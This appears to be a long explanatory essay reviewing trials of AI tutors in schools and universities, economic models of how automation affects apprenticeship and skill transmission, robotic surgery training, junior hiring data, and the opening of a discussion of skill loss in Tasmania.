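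Researchers usually report the results in *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If a test has an average of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10, about two thirds of students score between 50 and 70. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations on that test is 2.6 points, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to ahead of 60% of it. Human tutoring programs raise scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, according to Oreopoulos and Low, and mathematics practice software without a chatbot usually raises them by 0.05 to 0.20.

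Some studies test a single part of tutoring. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), fitting the order of practice problems to each student raised scores on a programming exam by 0.15 standard deviations. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found that AI help after a mistake made middle schoolers more likely to get the next attempt right. The benefit was much weaker on a later test, and the best evidence for it came from students who had both AI help and a requirement to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

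### Two trials in which students learned more

In the autumn of 2023, Kestin, Miller and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students two lessons in consecutive weeks, one on surface tension and one on fluid flow. Half took the first lesson with an AI tutor at home and the second in class, and the other half did the reverse, so the researchers could compare each student's results from both methods. On tests straight after each lesson, students had learned roughly twice as much with the tutor as in class. They reported the results in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024), which appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

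The class was a demanding comparison because Kestin doesn't lecture much. His students work on problems together and hear the explanation after they have struggled a little. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reports that he tried to reproduce this in the tutor, which had instructions to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. He also gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for the class. Both lessons therefore drew on the same teacher's preparation, but the tutor worked with one student at a time.

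Students took the test immediately, so it didn't measure what they remembered a month later. They were also Harvard undergraduates, who are unusually good at learning from a lesson. According to Harvard (2024), the researchers recommend a modest use of the tutor, which would introduce students to new material at home so they could spend class time on harder problems and group work.

The Sierra Leone trial is closer to ordinary schooling. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), from Google's LearnLM team and the education organization Fab AI, covers 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. The researchers randomly chose half the classes to spend two of their four weekly periods with Guided Learning, a setting of Google's Gemini that asks questions instead of giving solutions. The teacher introduced the topic and wrote the opening prompts. Students worked in pairs at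 a shared device, one typing and the other taking notes, and the class discussed the work afterwards. After eight weeks, these classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others on a test written and run by an outside firm. By the researchers' benchmark, that gain equals more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries.

The true effect could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49, so the benefit could be large or very small. Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. A student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while a student who started one below gained about 0.06. Scores rose by about 0.35 in the eighth grade but fell slightly in the seventh. Only 16 of the classes were seventh grade, so the difference between grades may be partly luck, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes that tutors will most help the children who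 know least.

The comparison classes carried on as usual, without the devices or the work in pairs, so some of the gain may have come from either of these, or from excitement at using a tablet. Teachers described children rushing to lessons, but eight weeks is too short to tell whether their enthusiasm would last.

The logs of the students' conversations are more encouraging. In the first week, 25% of the messages were in conversations aimed at getting a solution, and by the last week of November that share had fallen to 1%. Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2% of its messages. The students seem to have stopped asking for answers when the program wouldn't give them, although the prompts their teachers wrote may have helped.

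The teachers also said they had learned new ways to teach fractions, ratios and place value. In the Turkish trial of an assistant for teachers, by contrast, students of the weaker teachers did worse. One Sierra Leonean teacher who used to struggle with lesson notes now prepares them with Gemini nearly every day, which could mean the teacher is improving or has come to rely on it. Oreopoulos and Low cite better evidence from a live tutoring experiment in which AI gave human tutors suggestions while they worked. The tutors' students mastered four percentage points more topics, and students of the least experienced tutors gained most. The experiment didn't show whether the tutors would teach better once the suggestions stopped.

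### When students don't ask for help

Oreopoulos and Low ran a trial for two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools to study what happens when students have long-term access to a tutor and decide how much to use it. The students were behind in mathematics and already had a daily remedial session. In randomly chosen grades, they practiced on Khan Academy, a free learning website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but doesn't give answers. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in most schools included some practice software without a chatbot.

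Scores rose by 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by 0.08 in the second year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, instead stresses the paper's figure of 0.14, which the researchers calculate for students who took part for a full year. That figure would be too high if students who caught up and left the remedial sessions kept some of what they had learned there. Either way, the gains are about what earlier research would predict from the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without AI.

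The likely reason is that students barely used the tutor. Although 96% tried it at least once, in the second year, for which the researchers had every message, the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of sessions with a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and another 24% were clicks on a suggested prompt. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. One student worked out that an angle had to be 60 degrees because it was the only one smaller than a right angle. Another asked for an essay on the history of pizza, and a third wanted the answer because the problem was already marked wrong and redoing it seemed pointless.

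In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself, and the researchers saw no change in how often students wrote. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor was ready for any keen student who wanted one, but "the issue is that most students don't use it that way." Low use is an old problem with educational software. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes the "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about one student in twenty uses such programs as much as their makers recommend.

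Teachers can raise that share. Barshay reports on Goblins, a mathematics tutor that 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona could use during the last school year. Teachers chose the problems, and students could talk aloud to a cartoon of their own teacher in one of several languages. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, which is not much practice. They scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used Goblins less. Nobody assigned students to use it more or less, so those who used it more may have been keener on mathematics.

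More use doesn't guarantee more learning. Oreopoulos and Low mention a study of a reading program that children in American elementary schools used for only minutes a week. When human tutors encouraged them, the children used it more, but their reading didn't improve.

### A tutor that seemed to lower grades

The worst result for AI tutoring comes from the University of Maryland, which wanted to test a study assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and drew on course materials that instructors selected. Liu, Sweet and colleagues reported the results in October 2026 in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. (Jing Liu, who led the trial, is not the Liu of the fraction experiments.) The researchers randomly gave the assistant to the classes of 15 of 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students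 between them. Where both groups taught the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in the classes with the assistant. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is nearly 4 points. Participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments was also much lower in those classes, by 0.90 standard deviations.

These effects are very large, and Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the assistant caused them. Only about 15% of the students who had access to it ever used it, and roughly 40% of those used it for a single session. For these users to account for all the harm, each would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, which is an implausibly large effect for asking a chatbot questions.

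The assistant could have harmed students who never opened it, because an official assistant on the course page may have made them feel freer to use ChatGPT for their assignments. Liu and colleagues say the results have to be interpreted in light of the wide use of AI at the university and beyond. The trial compared only 15 instructors with 15 others, and instructors set the grades, so a few strict graders in one group could also account for a good part of the gap.

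The study also provides little evidence about tutoring, because the assistant answered questions directly by default. It had a tutor mode that led students toward an answer, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end of term. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Students who used the assistant were more likely than other students in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. If they did ask fewer, they lost a little of the contact through which students learn what the course notes leave out.

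### What the better results have in common

| | Harvard | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided when students used the AI | The lesson consisted of it | The teacher | The student | The student |
| Whether it gave answers | After encouraging an attempt | Very rarely | No | Usually, on request |
| Actual use | A whole lesson | 69% of students reached 12 hours | In 17% of sessions with a mistake | 15% of students, at least once |
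| Measure | Test right after the lesson | Outside test after eight weeks | District test each term | Final course grade |
| Result | About double the learning | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD |

A tutor's refusal to give answers matters less than the Turkish mathematics trial might suggest. The chatbot that gave hints in that trial did little harm, but Khanmigo also withheld answers, and students mostly ignored it. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) even found that restricting when students could use a tutor lowered their scores. They had 334 university students prepare for an exam with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor they could open only after a period of reading on their own, or with a tutor they could use at any time. Students with free access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who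 had to wait.

But that experiment paid students for good exam results, so they had a reason to understand the material. The students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, who learned more with ordinary AI tools, also knew they were there to study. A week later, they wrote essays without AI that were better in style and relevance, which eases the worry that they had given up useful writing practice. Apparently, people who want to learn can do so with a tool that would also give them the answer. Withholding answers mainly protects students who don't especially want to learn, and in Tennessee those students could choose not to use the tutor.

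Supervision seems to matter more. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), unlike in Maryland, instructors designed the AI activities for their own courses. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) involved 165 students at five British secondary schools. An expert read each message from Google's tutoring model and could rewrite it before the student saw it. The students did at least as well as those with a human tutor alone, but the arrangement needs a person who already knows how to tutor.

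Results also depend on whether students are tested with or without AI. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* relays the main warning of the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, that students often do better work while they have AI, but the advantage often disappears or reverses when they lose access. This happened with plain GPT-4 in the Turkish trial.

### How much weight the studies can bear

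Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of papers that each pool many studies of AI in education. All 39 papers reached a favorable conclusion, but the auditors found serious flaws in them, and pooling weak studies does not make the evidence stronger.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November review by the Stanford research group SCALE, is much stricter. Out of 1,686 papers, it counts only 52 studies that can separate cause from coincidence. The number was 20 in March, so the field is growing quickly, but only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools, and the reviewers advise against generalizing from them. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that, overall, students tended to learn more when AI explained things or set them practice than when it did their work, but neither use helped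 reliably.

This agrees with the experiments on fractions and on Trio, which makes the pattern reasonably believable, but it is still a tendency across very different studies, most of them short. The update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) included papers published through June 2026, so it left out the Tennessee and Maryland trials. Both would have made the results less favorable. However, Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a likely range of 0.08 to 0.29.

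Individual trials have weaknesses that don't show in the averages. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British students revising for their science exams with an AI tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those without one. But almost a third of the 929 students never took the final test, and more of them were from the group without the tutor. If the missing students differed between the groups, that could account for part of the gain. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American test for entry to graduate school, but it counted gains as equivalent if they were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, which is about the size of the whole effect in Sierra Leone.

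The AI in these trials is also old. Students in Sierra Leone used Gemini 2.5 and then Gemini 3, and newer models are much more capable. A tutor that remembers a child's mistakes from last year, talks aloud and detects when she is about to give up might hold her attention far better than Khanmigo's chat window did, but nobody has tested that over a school year. The same progress also improves the assistants that do students' homework for them.

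### Who still wants the child to learn

On an optimistic view, AI could strengthen the passing on of skills by giving every child a patient tutor for very little money. The Tennessee program cost about $15 per student per year. If a community wanted to keep a skill alive, a shortage of people able to teach it would matter much less, and AI might even teach skills that no living person has.

In nearly all the successful trials, though, an adult had decided that the students should learn something and had set aside the time. In Sierra Leone, a monitor stayed at each school, and the teacher walked around checking that pairs were working. The researchers also locked every account to Guided Learning, so the students couldn't switch to ordinary Gemini and ask for the answers, something a child with a phone at home can usually do in a few seconds.

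Schools can influence that choice. In a Chilean experiment described in J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, guidance on how to use a course assistant made college students much more likely to work through problems with it step by step, and they learned more. Almost all of them already used ChatGPT or something similar, and the guidance didn't increase that use. So some students will choose the slower tool if they are shown how and why to use it. These students were adults who had chosen to attend college, and a twelve-year-old who is behind in mathematics may be harder to persuade.

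AI tutoring also raises the question of whom an aligned AI should serve. The Tennessee student who demanded the answer was the user, but Khanmigo refused because Khan Academy and the school wanted the student to learn. It failed if an aligned AI should simply do what the user asks. It was a good tutor only because it put the adults' wishes, and perhaps those the student will have at twenty, ahead of what the student wanted at the time. A company that sells an assistant directly to teenagers has less reason to do the same.

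Cheaper tutors don't give adults a reason to want children taught. Sierra Leone's government has put more than a fifth of its budget into free schooling, and Tennessee schools test every student's mathematics each term, but they do this while people still need to be able to calculate. If Russell is right that the rewards for learning will fade along with the need for it, the tutors will still work, but fewer adults will set aside an hour for them or stop children from using something else.

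## How workplaces train the next experts

Employers, unlike schools, teach beginners because the beginners do useful work while they learn. A new lawyer reviews contracts, a new programmer fixes small bugs, and a trainee surgeon holds tissue out of the way. All of them watch someone more experienced decide what to do next. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, call these simple tasks "the curriculum" that prepares people for senior work. AI can now do many of these tasks, and an employer who no longer needs a beginner's work may not hire one.

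A child could have a good AI tutor, strict parents and excellent exam results and still not become an expert, because nobody would give her a first job.

### Why beginners pay with work

Suppose the granddaughter who never learned to read a lease decides to become a property lawyer. She can study the law from books, but she needs an experienced lawyer's expensive time to gain tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which clause will matter in a dispute between a landlord and a tenant.

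A law firm has little reason to train a new lawyer for free. The economist Luis Garicano explains why in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, using an argument from Gary Becker. If a firm pays to teach someone a skill that is also useful at other firms, a rival can hire her away as soon as she has learned it. Firms get around this by having beginners do work that brings in money while they learn. Garicano writes that a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, so it recovers the cost of training her before she can leave.

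She might offer to pay for the training instead, but few 23-year-olds have the money. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026), Enrique Ide gives two reasons why she couldn't borrow it. Nobody outside the firm can check whether the expert passed the knowledge on, so it is hard to write an enforceable contract for the training. And if she doesn't repay the loan, the bank can't repossess what she has learned. (Students do borrow for university, but governments often back those loans, and a degree is much easier to verify than good judgment.) So all she can offer is her work.

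Ide points to two signs that beginners do make this kind of trade to learn. Junior investment bankers routinely work 100 to 110 hours a week, and the consulting firm McKinsey accepts 0.6% of applicants. Ide admits that people might put up with this for a famous name on their résumés rather than for the training. He also cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of a large American company that closed offices and later called staff back. Young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code, which is more direct evidence that people learn from being near experts.

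### Ide's model

Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, turned this exchange into a mathematical model, which he first circulated in 2025 and revised in June 2026. Everyone in the model lives for two periods, first as a beginner and then as an expert. Experts differ in skill (q). To complete a project, an expert needs N simple tasks done. Machines can do I of these tasks better than people, and beginners do the rest, so each expert takes on N − I beginners. The project's output is q × m^I × h^(N − I), where m is a machine's productivity at a task and h, which is smaller, is a beginner's.

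A beginner who works beside an expert of skill q becomes an expert of skill q in the next period. Ide assumes that each working expert trains more than one beginner (N − I > 1). Because the model has as many beginners as experts, the best experts can train all the beginners. The worst experts train no one, so their methods are not passed on. Skill spreads because each generation learns from the best experts of the one before.

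Beginners will accept lower pay to work with a better expert, but wages can't fall below zero, and most of Ide's results depend on this limit. Suppose, for illustration, that a beginner can earn 30 with an expert who has nothing to teach her. A fairly good expert would raise her later income by 20 in today's money, so she would work there for as little as 10. The best expert would raise it by 80, so the beginner would work for nothing and pay up to 50 on top, but she doesn't have 50. The best expert therefore gets free labor and has more applicants than places.

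Now suppose somebody invents a machine that is worth 10 more to the best expert than a beginner's free labor. The expert buys it. The expert gains 10, and the beginner loses a place that was worth 50 more to her than her next best choice. If she could have paid, she would have outbid the machine. (Nobody has to work for literally nothing for this to happen. In Ide's interpretation, a wage of zero also stands for long hours at low pay.)

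### The same number of jobs, but less skill

The displaced beginner in the model finds work with a less skilled expert who previously couldn't attract anyone, and learns what that expert knows. A small hypothetical example shows how this affects the next generation. There are three experts, with skills of 10, 4 and 1, and six beginners.

If each project needs three beginners, the experts with skills of 10 and 4 train all six beginners. Three end up with a skill of 10 and three with a skill of 4, for an average of 7. If a machine replaces one beginner on each project, those two experts have room for only four. The other two go to the expert with a skill of 1, and the next generation's average falls to 5.

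Output can rise at the same time. Suppose each team's output equals its expert's skill, and the machine makes every team 20% more productive. Before the machine, the two working teams produced 10 + 4 = 14. Afterwards, three teams produce (10 + 4 + 1) × 1.2 = 18. All six beginners have jobs in both cases, so a government that tracked only output and junior employment would see no sign of a problem.

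The original three experts also averaged 5, so skill hasn't fallen, but the machine has prevented an improvement. In Ide's main result, too, automation slows the growth of skill without reversing it. In this small example, the loss is only a delay, because nobody can do better than 10. With six new beginners each time, everyone would reach 10 after two more rounds of training instead of one.

The loss is permanent in Ide's model because he assumes that skill has no upper limit and that a few experts are always far better than the rest. In the long run, output grows by a factor of (N − I)^θ per generation, where N − I is the number of beginners per expert and θ measures how far the best experts stand out from the others. Ide's graphs use a θ of 0.5. At that value, output grows by about 30% per generation with 1.7 beginners per expert, and by about 10% if further automation reduces that number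 to 1.2.

With the rest of Ide's numbers, output jumps by 68% when the new machines arrive. Three generations later it is about what it would have been without them, and a generation after that it is 16% below that level. Ide chose the input values to draw a graph, and nobody has measured θ for lawyers. But the example shows why the damage would be easy to miss. Output rises at once for people alive at the time, and then the loss builds up slowly among people who don't know what they might have learned. Ide proves that the loss outweighs the gain if society gives enough weight to later generations.

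Ide leaves a worse case out of his main results to show that the harm doesn't depend on it. If machines take over so many tasks that each expert needs fewer than one beginner, some beginners find no expert and learn nothing. AI that does most tasks better than people would probably cause this. These young people would literally be never-skilled, however well they had done at school.

### When automation spreads skill

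Machines may also save experts time, which can reverse the result. Suppose the best expert in the example used to spend all her time supervising one project, but can supervise three with the machines. Each project still needs only two beginners, so she can now train all six. The experts with skills of 4 and 1 train nobody, and the next generation's skill averages 10.

| | Who trains | What the six beginners learn | Average skill |
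|---|---|---|---|
| Three beginners per expert | The experts with 10 and 4 | 10, 10, 10, 4, 4, 4 | 7 |
| Two beginners per expert | All three experts | 10, 10, 4, 4, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Two beginners per project, and the best expert runs three projects | The expert with 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 |

Ide calls this a *scale effect*. It is the larger effect only if the machines save a lot of supervision. If they are barely better than beginners, or if the expert still spends nearly all her time on the tasks that people do, she can't take on many more projects. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the first kind of automation better. More capable AI would free more of the expert's time but leave fewer tasks for beginners.

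The bottom row of the table also depends on the assumption that one person can teach six people as well as two. In an extension of the model, Ide gives each beginner less of the expert's attention as her group grows. In that case some automation might even help, because the beginners who remain get more of her time. Another extension includes simple tasks that teach nothing, perhaps filing or booking meeting rooms, which machines can take over without any loss of skill.

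A more important limitation for a world with aligned AI is that, in Ide's main model, beginners can learn from an expert only by working beside her. Ide mentions in his conclusion that AI might capture tacit knowledge and teach it to anyone who asks. The customer-service assistant that passed on the habits of a firm's best agents was an early step toward this. If AI can do the same for law or surgery, the expert's time will no longer limit how many people can learn. Beginners would still need somewhere to practice and a reason to do it.

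### How much an apprentice is worth

In Ide's main model, every beginner finds an expert willing to take her. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) studies one expert and one apprentice, and asks whether the expert still benefits from training the apprentice. The apprentice has no money either and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the expert passes on knowledge gradually and gets cheap work in the meantime.

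*Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Kim, 2026) uses a law firm to explain how AI changes this bargain. AI now does the routine paperwork, so a junior lawyer has to know more before she is useful. She starts on harder work and finishes her training sooner, which leaves the partners fewer years to profit from her. In Rayo's words, "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing." But AI also makes a well-trained junior more productive and gives her more to learn. If her value once trained rises faster than the minimum she must know to be useful, the firm will want her more than before.

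In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo divide the output of a fully trained person by the output of a beginner who knows just enough to do better than AI. They prove that if this ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if that beginner produces work worth $100 an hour, a fully trained lawyer would have to produce more than about $272 an hour. Below the threshold, training gets shorter, the expert has less knowledge left to sell, and further advances in AI could end the career.

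An apprenticeship below the threshold may survive, because it may still earn the expert something, though less than before. But if AI is so capable that a trained human working with it is hardly better than AI alone, the ratio is close to one, and the expert has almost nothing to gain from training anyone. Rayo describes the outcome as a society in which "we start losing knowledge."

The two models also differ in who can be harmed. As Afrouzi and colleagues point out, Garicano and Rayo's model has no effects on outsiders, so an apprenticeship ends only when it no longer benefits the two people in it. In Ide's model, a decision that suits the expert can harm people who haven't been born, because today's beginners will be their only teachers.

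Afrouzi and colleagues argue that the same economy could end up in either of two stable states. In one, senior people use AI to develop new products and services, which create new tasks for beginners to learn on, and some of those beginners become the next senior people. Cheaper AI then makes everyone more skilled. In the other, which they call a *human-capital trap*, firms automate so many beginners' tasks that few people become skilled enough to create new ones, and cheaper AI makes this shortage worse. They cite Shen and Tamkin's trial with programmers as direct evidence that AI can reduce learning on the job.

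In the model, firms make about the same profit in both states, and workers bear nearly all the loss. If that is right, companies will have little incentive to avoid the trap. No single firm could avoid it anyway, because the people it trains can leave, and the skills of a whole profession depend on what thousands of other firms do.

### Surgeons who watched

Robots changed surgical training well before ChatGPT, so surgeons' experience offers a partial check on these theories. In open surgery, the surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so a resident begins with small jobs such as holding and stitching and does a little more each month. With a surgical robot, one surgeon at a console can control all the instruments, and the resident may have little to do but watch.

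Matt Beane, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent two years comparing how residents learned open and robotic surgery for *Shadow Learning* (2018). He watched 94 operations, totaling 478 hours, at five hospitals and then interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more, according to his IEEE Spectrum article *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). Residents learned open surgery well in the usual way. In robotic surgery, Beane told UC Santa Barbara, they got "ten to twenty times less practice", and most didn't learn to do it properly.

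A few did learn, in one of three ways. Some specialized in robotics at the expense of the rest of their training. Some spent their spare time on simulators and YouTube videos of operations. Others ended up operating with little supervision, on procedures they could only just manage. Beane calls these practices *shadow learning* because they all went against the accepted way of training surgeons.

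The robots didn't replace surgeons, and the residents kept their posts and stood in the same room as the best surgeons in the country. Most residents still didn't learn the experts' skills, although Ide's assumption that working beside an expert is enough implies that they should have. This suggests that beginners have to do some of the difficult work themselves, as the girl with the fractions did. Counting junior jobs, or even checking who works with whom, could therefore miss a failure to learn.

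Beane found no general loss of motivation among residents. Some wanted the skill badly enough to learn it by irregular means, though this may have put patients at some risk. But these residents could expect good careers if they succeeded. A young person would be less likely to spend her evenings on a simulator learning an operation that machines already perform better than any surgeon.

In The Conversation's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (2018), Beane extends the point to any technology that makes "trainee involvement optional". Beginners are slow and make mistakes, so experts usually work without them when they can. Residents can lose training simply because each surgeon prefers to finish the operation quickly and safely, even if nobody decides against training them. In *Problem Solving*, from the American Association for Physician Leadership, Beane says he and his colleagues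 have seen intelligent machines move trainees away from chances to learn in other workplaces too.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Evidence that AI is already reducing junior hiring comes mostly from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Relative to the less exposed occupations, young workers' employment in the more exposed ones fell by about 19%.

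That 19% gap is the study's main figure, and it has widened steadily from 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap for experienced workers in the same occupations, and the researchers find no sign that AI is destroying jobs across the economy. Firms have been hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them in unusual numbers.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked at individual firms. They used the résumés of about 65 million workers and a huge collection of job advertisements to identify 10,433 firms that had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work. Until the end of 2022, junior employment at these firms moved in parallel with junior employment elsewhere. Six quarters later, it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms, again mainly because of slower hiring. Senior employment showed no break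 in its trend.

Both teams are careful about blaming AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list three problems with their result. The gap between more and less exposed occupations was already widening at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. It shrinks when the researchers adjust for the education each occupation requires. It is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Two other findings point toward AI. The gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do the work rather than to help with it. The researchers still describe the gap without claiming that AI caused it.

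In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, junior employment began to fall in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. The timing is odd because AI could then replace very little of a junior employee's work. The researchers suspect that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If firms expected too much, the decline might be temporary, though that seemed more likely in 2023 than it does now. Firms that adopt AI also tend to be larger and may differ in other ways, although the researchers found no sign that higher interest rates explained the result.

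Ide lists several other studies that found smaller effects or the opposite. Johnston and Makridis report that younger American workers gained jobs and pay as AI spread, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the data may be too coarse. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had changed what people did at work but had little measurable effect on their earnings. In Brazil, de Souza found that AI displaced young workers from office jobs but helped them in production jobs.

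Young Americans are probably finding it harder to get into the occupations where AI is most useful. It is still unclear how much of this is due to AI.

### What hiring figures leave out

None of these studies measured people's skills. A graduate who doesn't get a job at a large software company might join a small one, go back to university, or become a nurse, and the large company's payroll records wouldn't show what she learned instead. Ide notes the same gap in his own explanation. Press reports describe graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, as his model predicts, but nobody has yet followed the graduates systematically. A smaller firm might also give a beginner more to do, and Beane's research on surgical residents suggests that this can matter more than having a famous surgeon in the room.

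Ordinary recessions provide better evidence that a first job affects skill. Ide cites Oyer, who found that economists who finished their doctorates in a bad year for academic jobs started at lower-ranked universities and produced less research for years afterwards. He also cites Arellano-Bover, who found that people who entered work in worse conditions had lower skills as adults even though they had stayed in education longer, so the extra schooling apparently didn't make up for what they would have learned at work. These studies show that a poor start does lasting harm. They don't show that AI is causing poor starts, and the people studied had jobs in economies that needed their skills.

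In the hopeful version of Garicano and Rayo's story, juniors stop doing paperwork and start earlier on harder tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that at firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior jobs, but tasks that senior people usually do didn't noticeably replace them. Advertisements describe jobs only roughly, and firms may need years to redesign those jobs. So far, though, junior jobs seem to be losing tasks faster than they gain them.

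Young people have noticed the job market, and fewer are studying computing. In the autumn of 2026, enrollment in computer and information science was down from a year earlier by 12.4% at American four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). These figures are preliminary, and the final ones will appear in January.

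The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) links the changes in enrollment to uncertainty about technology jobs because of AI, the cost of college, and new limits on federal loans for graduate students, though enrollment counts don't record why students chose a subject. Total undergraduate enrollment rose by 0.6%, and health programs at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%, so students weren't giving up on college.

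This fits one part of Russell's argument, that people learn difficult things largely because society rewards them for it. When the reward for programming looked less certain, many students chose something else within a year or two. But they moved to fields that still seemed to need people, which is sensible and not a sign of enfeeblement. Nobody knows what students would do if no subject led to a job. The figures also don't show that the next programmers will be worse, because the students who left may have been the least interested, and a smaller class might get more attention.

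### Paying for what beginners no longer earn

Ide's main advice for preserving training is to look at who teaches whom. A general subsidy for junior jobs could miss the problem, since in his model the number of jobs may not change at all. He suggests subsidizing junior jobs under highly skilled mentors, supporting apprenticeships and programs like medical residencies, or taxing or limiting tools that automate beginners' work where there is evidence of harm. His model assumes that everyone can see how skilled an expert is. In practice the best mentors would be hard to identify, and a subsidy might go to the most famous firms instead.

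Afrouzi and colleagues warn against taxing AI across the board, because the same technology also helps senior people create new work for beginners to learn on. They would tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidize spending on new ones at the same rate, which should be highest when the economy is closest to the trap. A tax office would have to decide whether a firm's AI was replacing old tasks or creating new ones, even though many firms use one subscription for both.

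Kim describes a more direct fix in which apprentices agree to work for low pay for a long period after their training, so that the expert gets her money back. This would restore the bargain that AI has weakened, but it would tie young people to one employer for years. Public grants or loans would avoid that at the taxpayer's expense. Rayo prefers better education. He wants universities to teach general principles that apply to many kinds of work, so that graduates start out able to do things AI can't do by itself.

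Rayo's remedy depends on what children have learned by the time they start work. As AI improves, the minimum a beginner needs to know rises, and schools and universities would have to teach more of what people used to learn in their first years at work. The trials of AI in mathematics suggest that some students may start work knowing less. The granddaughter would then have to catch up with her father's generation before she could start learning what the law firm now expects of beginners.

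Surgery suggests that other remedies, such as protected training posts, may not be enough. American surgical residents already hold such posts in some of the best hospitals in the world, and they still lost most of their practice when surgery became robotic. A subsidy would probably have to pay for the practice itself. For example, a hospital might require a resident to carry out a set part of every robotic operation, and accept that operations would take longer.

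In all three models, training is worth paying for because skilled people will produce more later. That reason holds as long as a trained lawyer with AI does better work than AI alone. If she eventually doesn't, a subsidy for her training would never pay for itself. A government could still train human lawyers and surgeons, as many governments still fund orchestras, but it would need a reason other than the work they do.

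## How a population loses a skill: the Tasmanian case

A skill that nobody pays for and few people want will become rarer. Anthropologists have asked whether a population can also lose skills that it still needs and still tries to teach. Their most discussed example is Tasmania, the large island south of Australia. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Joseph Henrich argued that Tasmanians lost several useful techniques because they had too few people to learn from. Other researchers have disputed his model, his reading of the archaeology, and the idea that anything went wrong in Tasmania.

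### The archaeological record

People walked to Tasmania from the Australian mainland about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, as the last ice age ended, the sea flooded the land they had crossed, leaving a strait that is now about 200 kilometers wide. The Tasmanians then lived apart from everyone else until Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century. By that time they had about two dozen kinds of tools. Men hunted with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal people across the strait used nearly all of the same tools and hundreds of others, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

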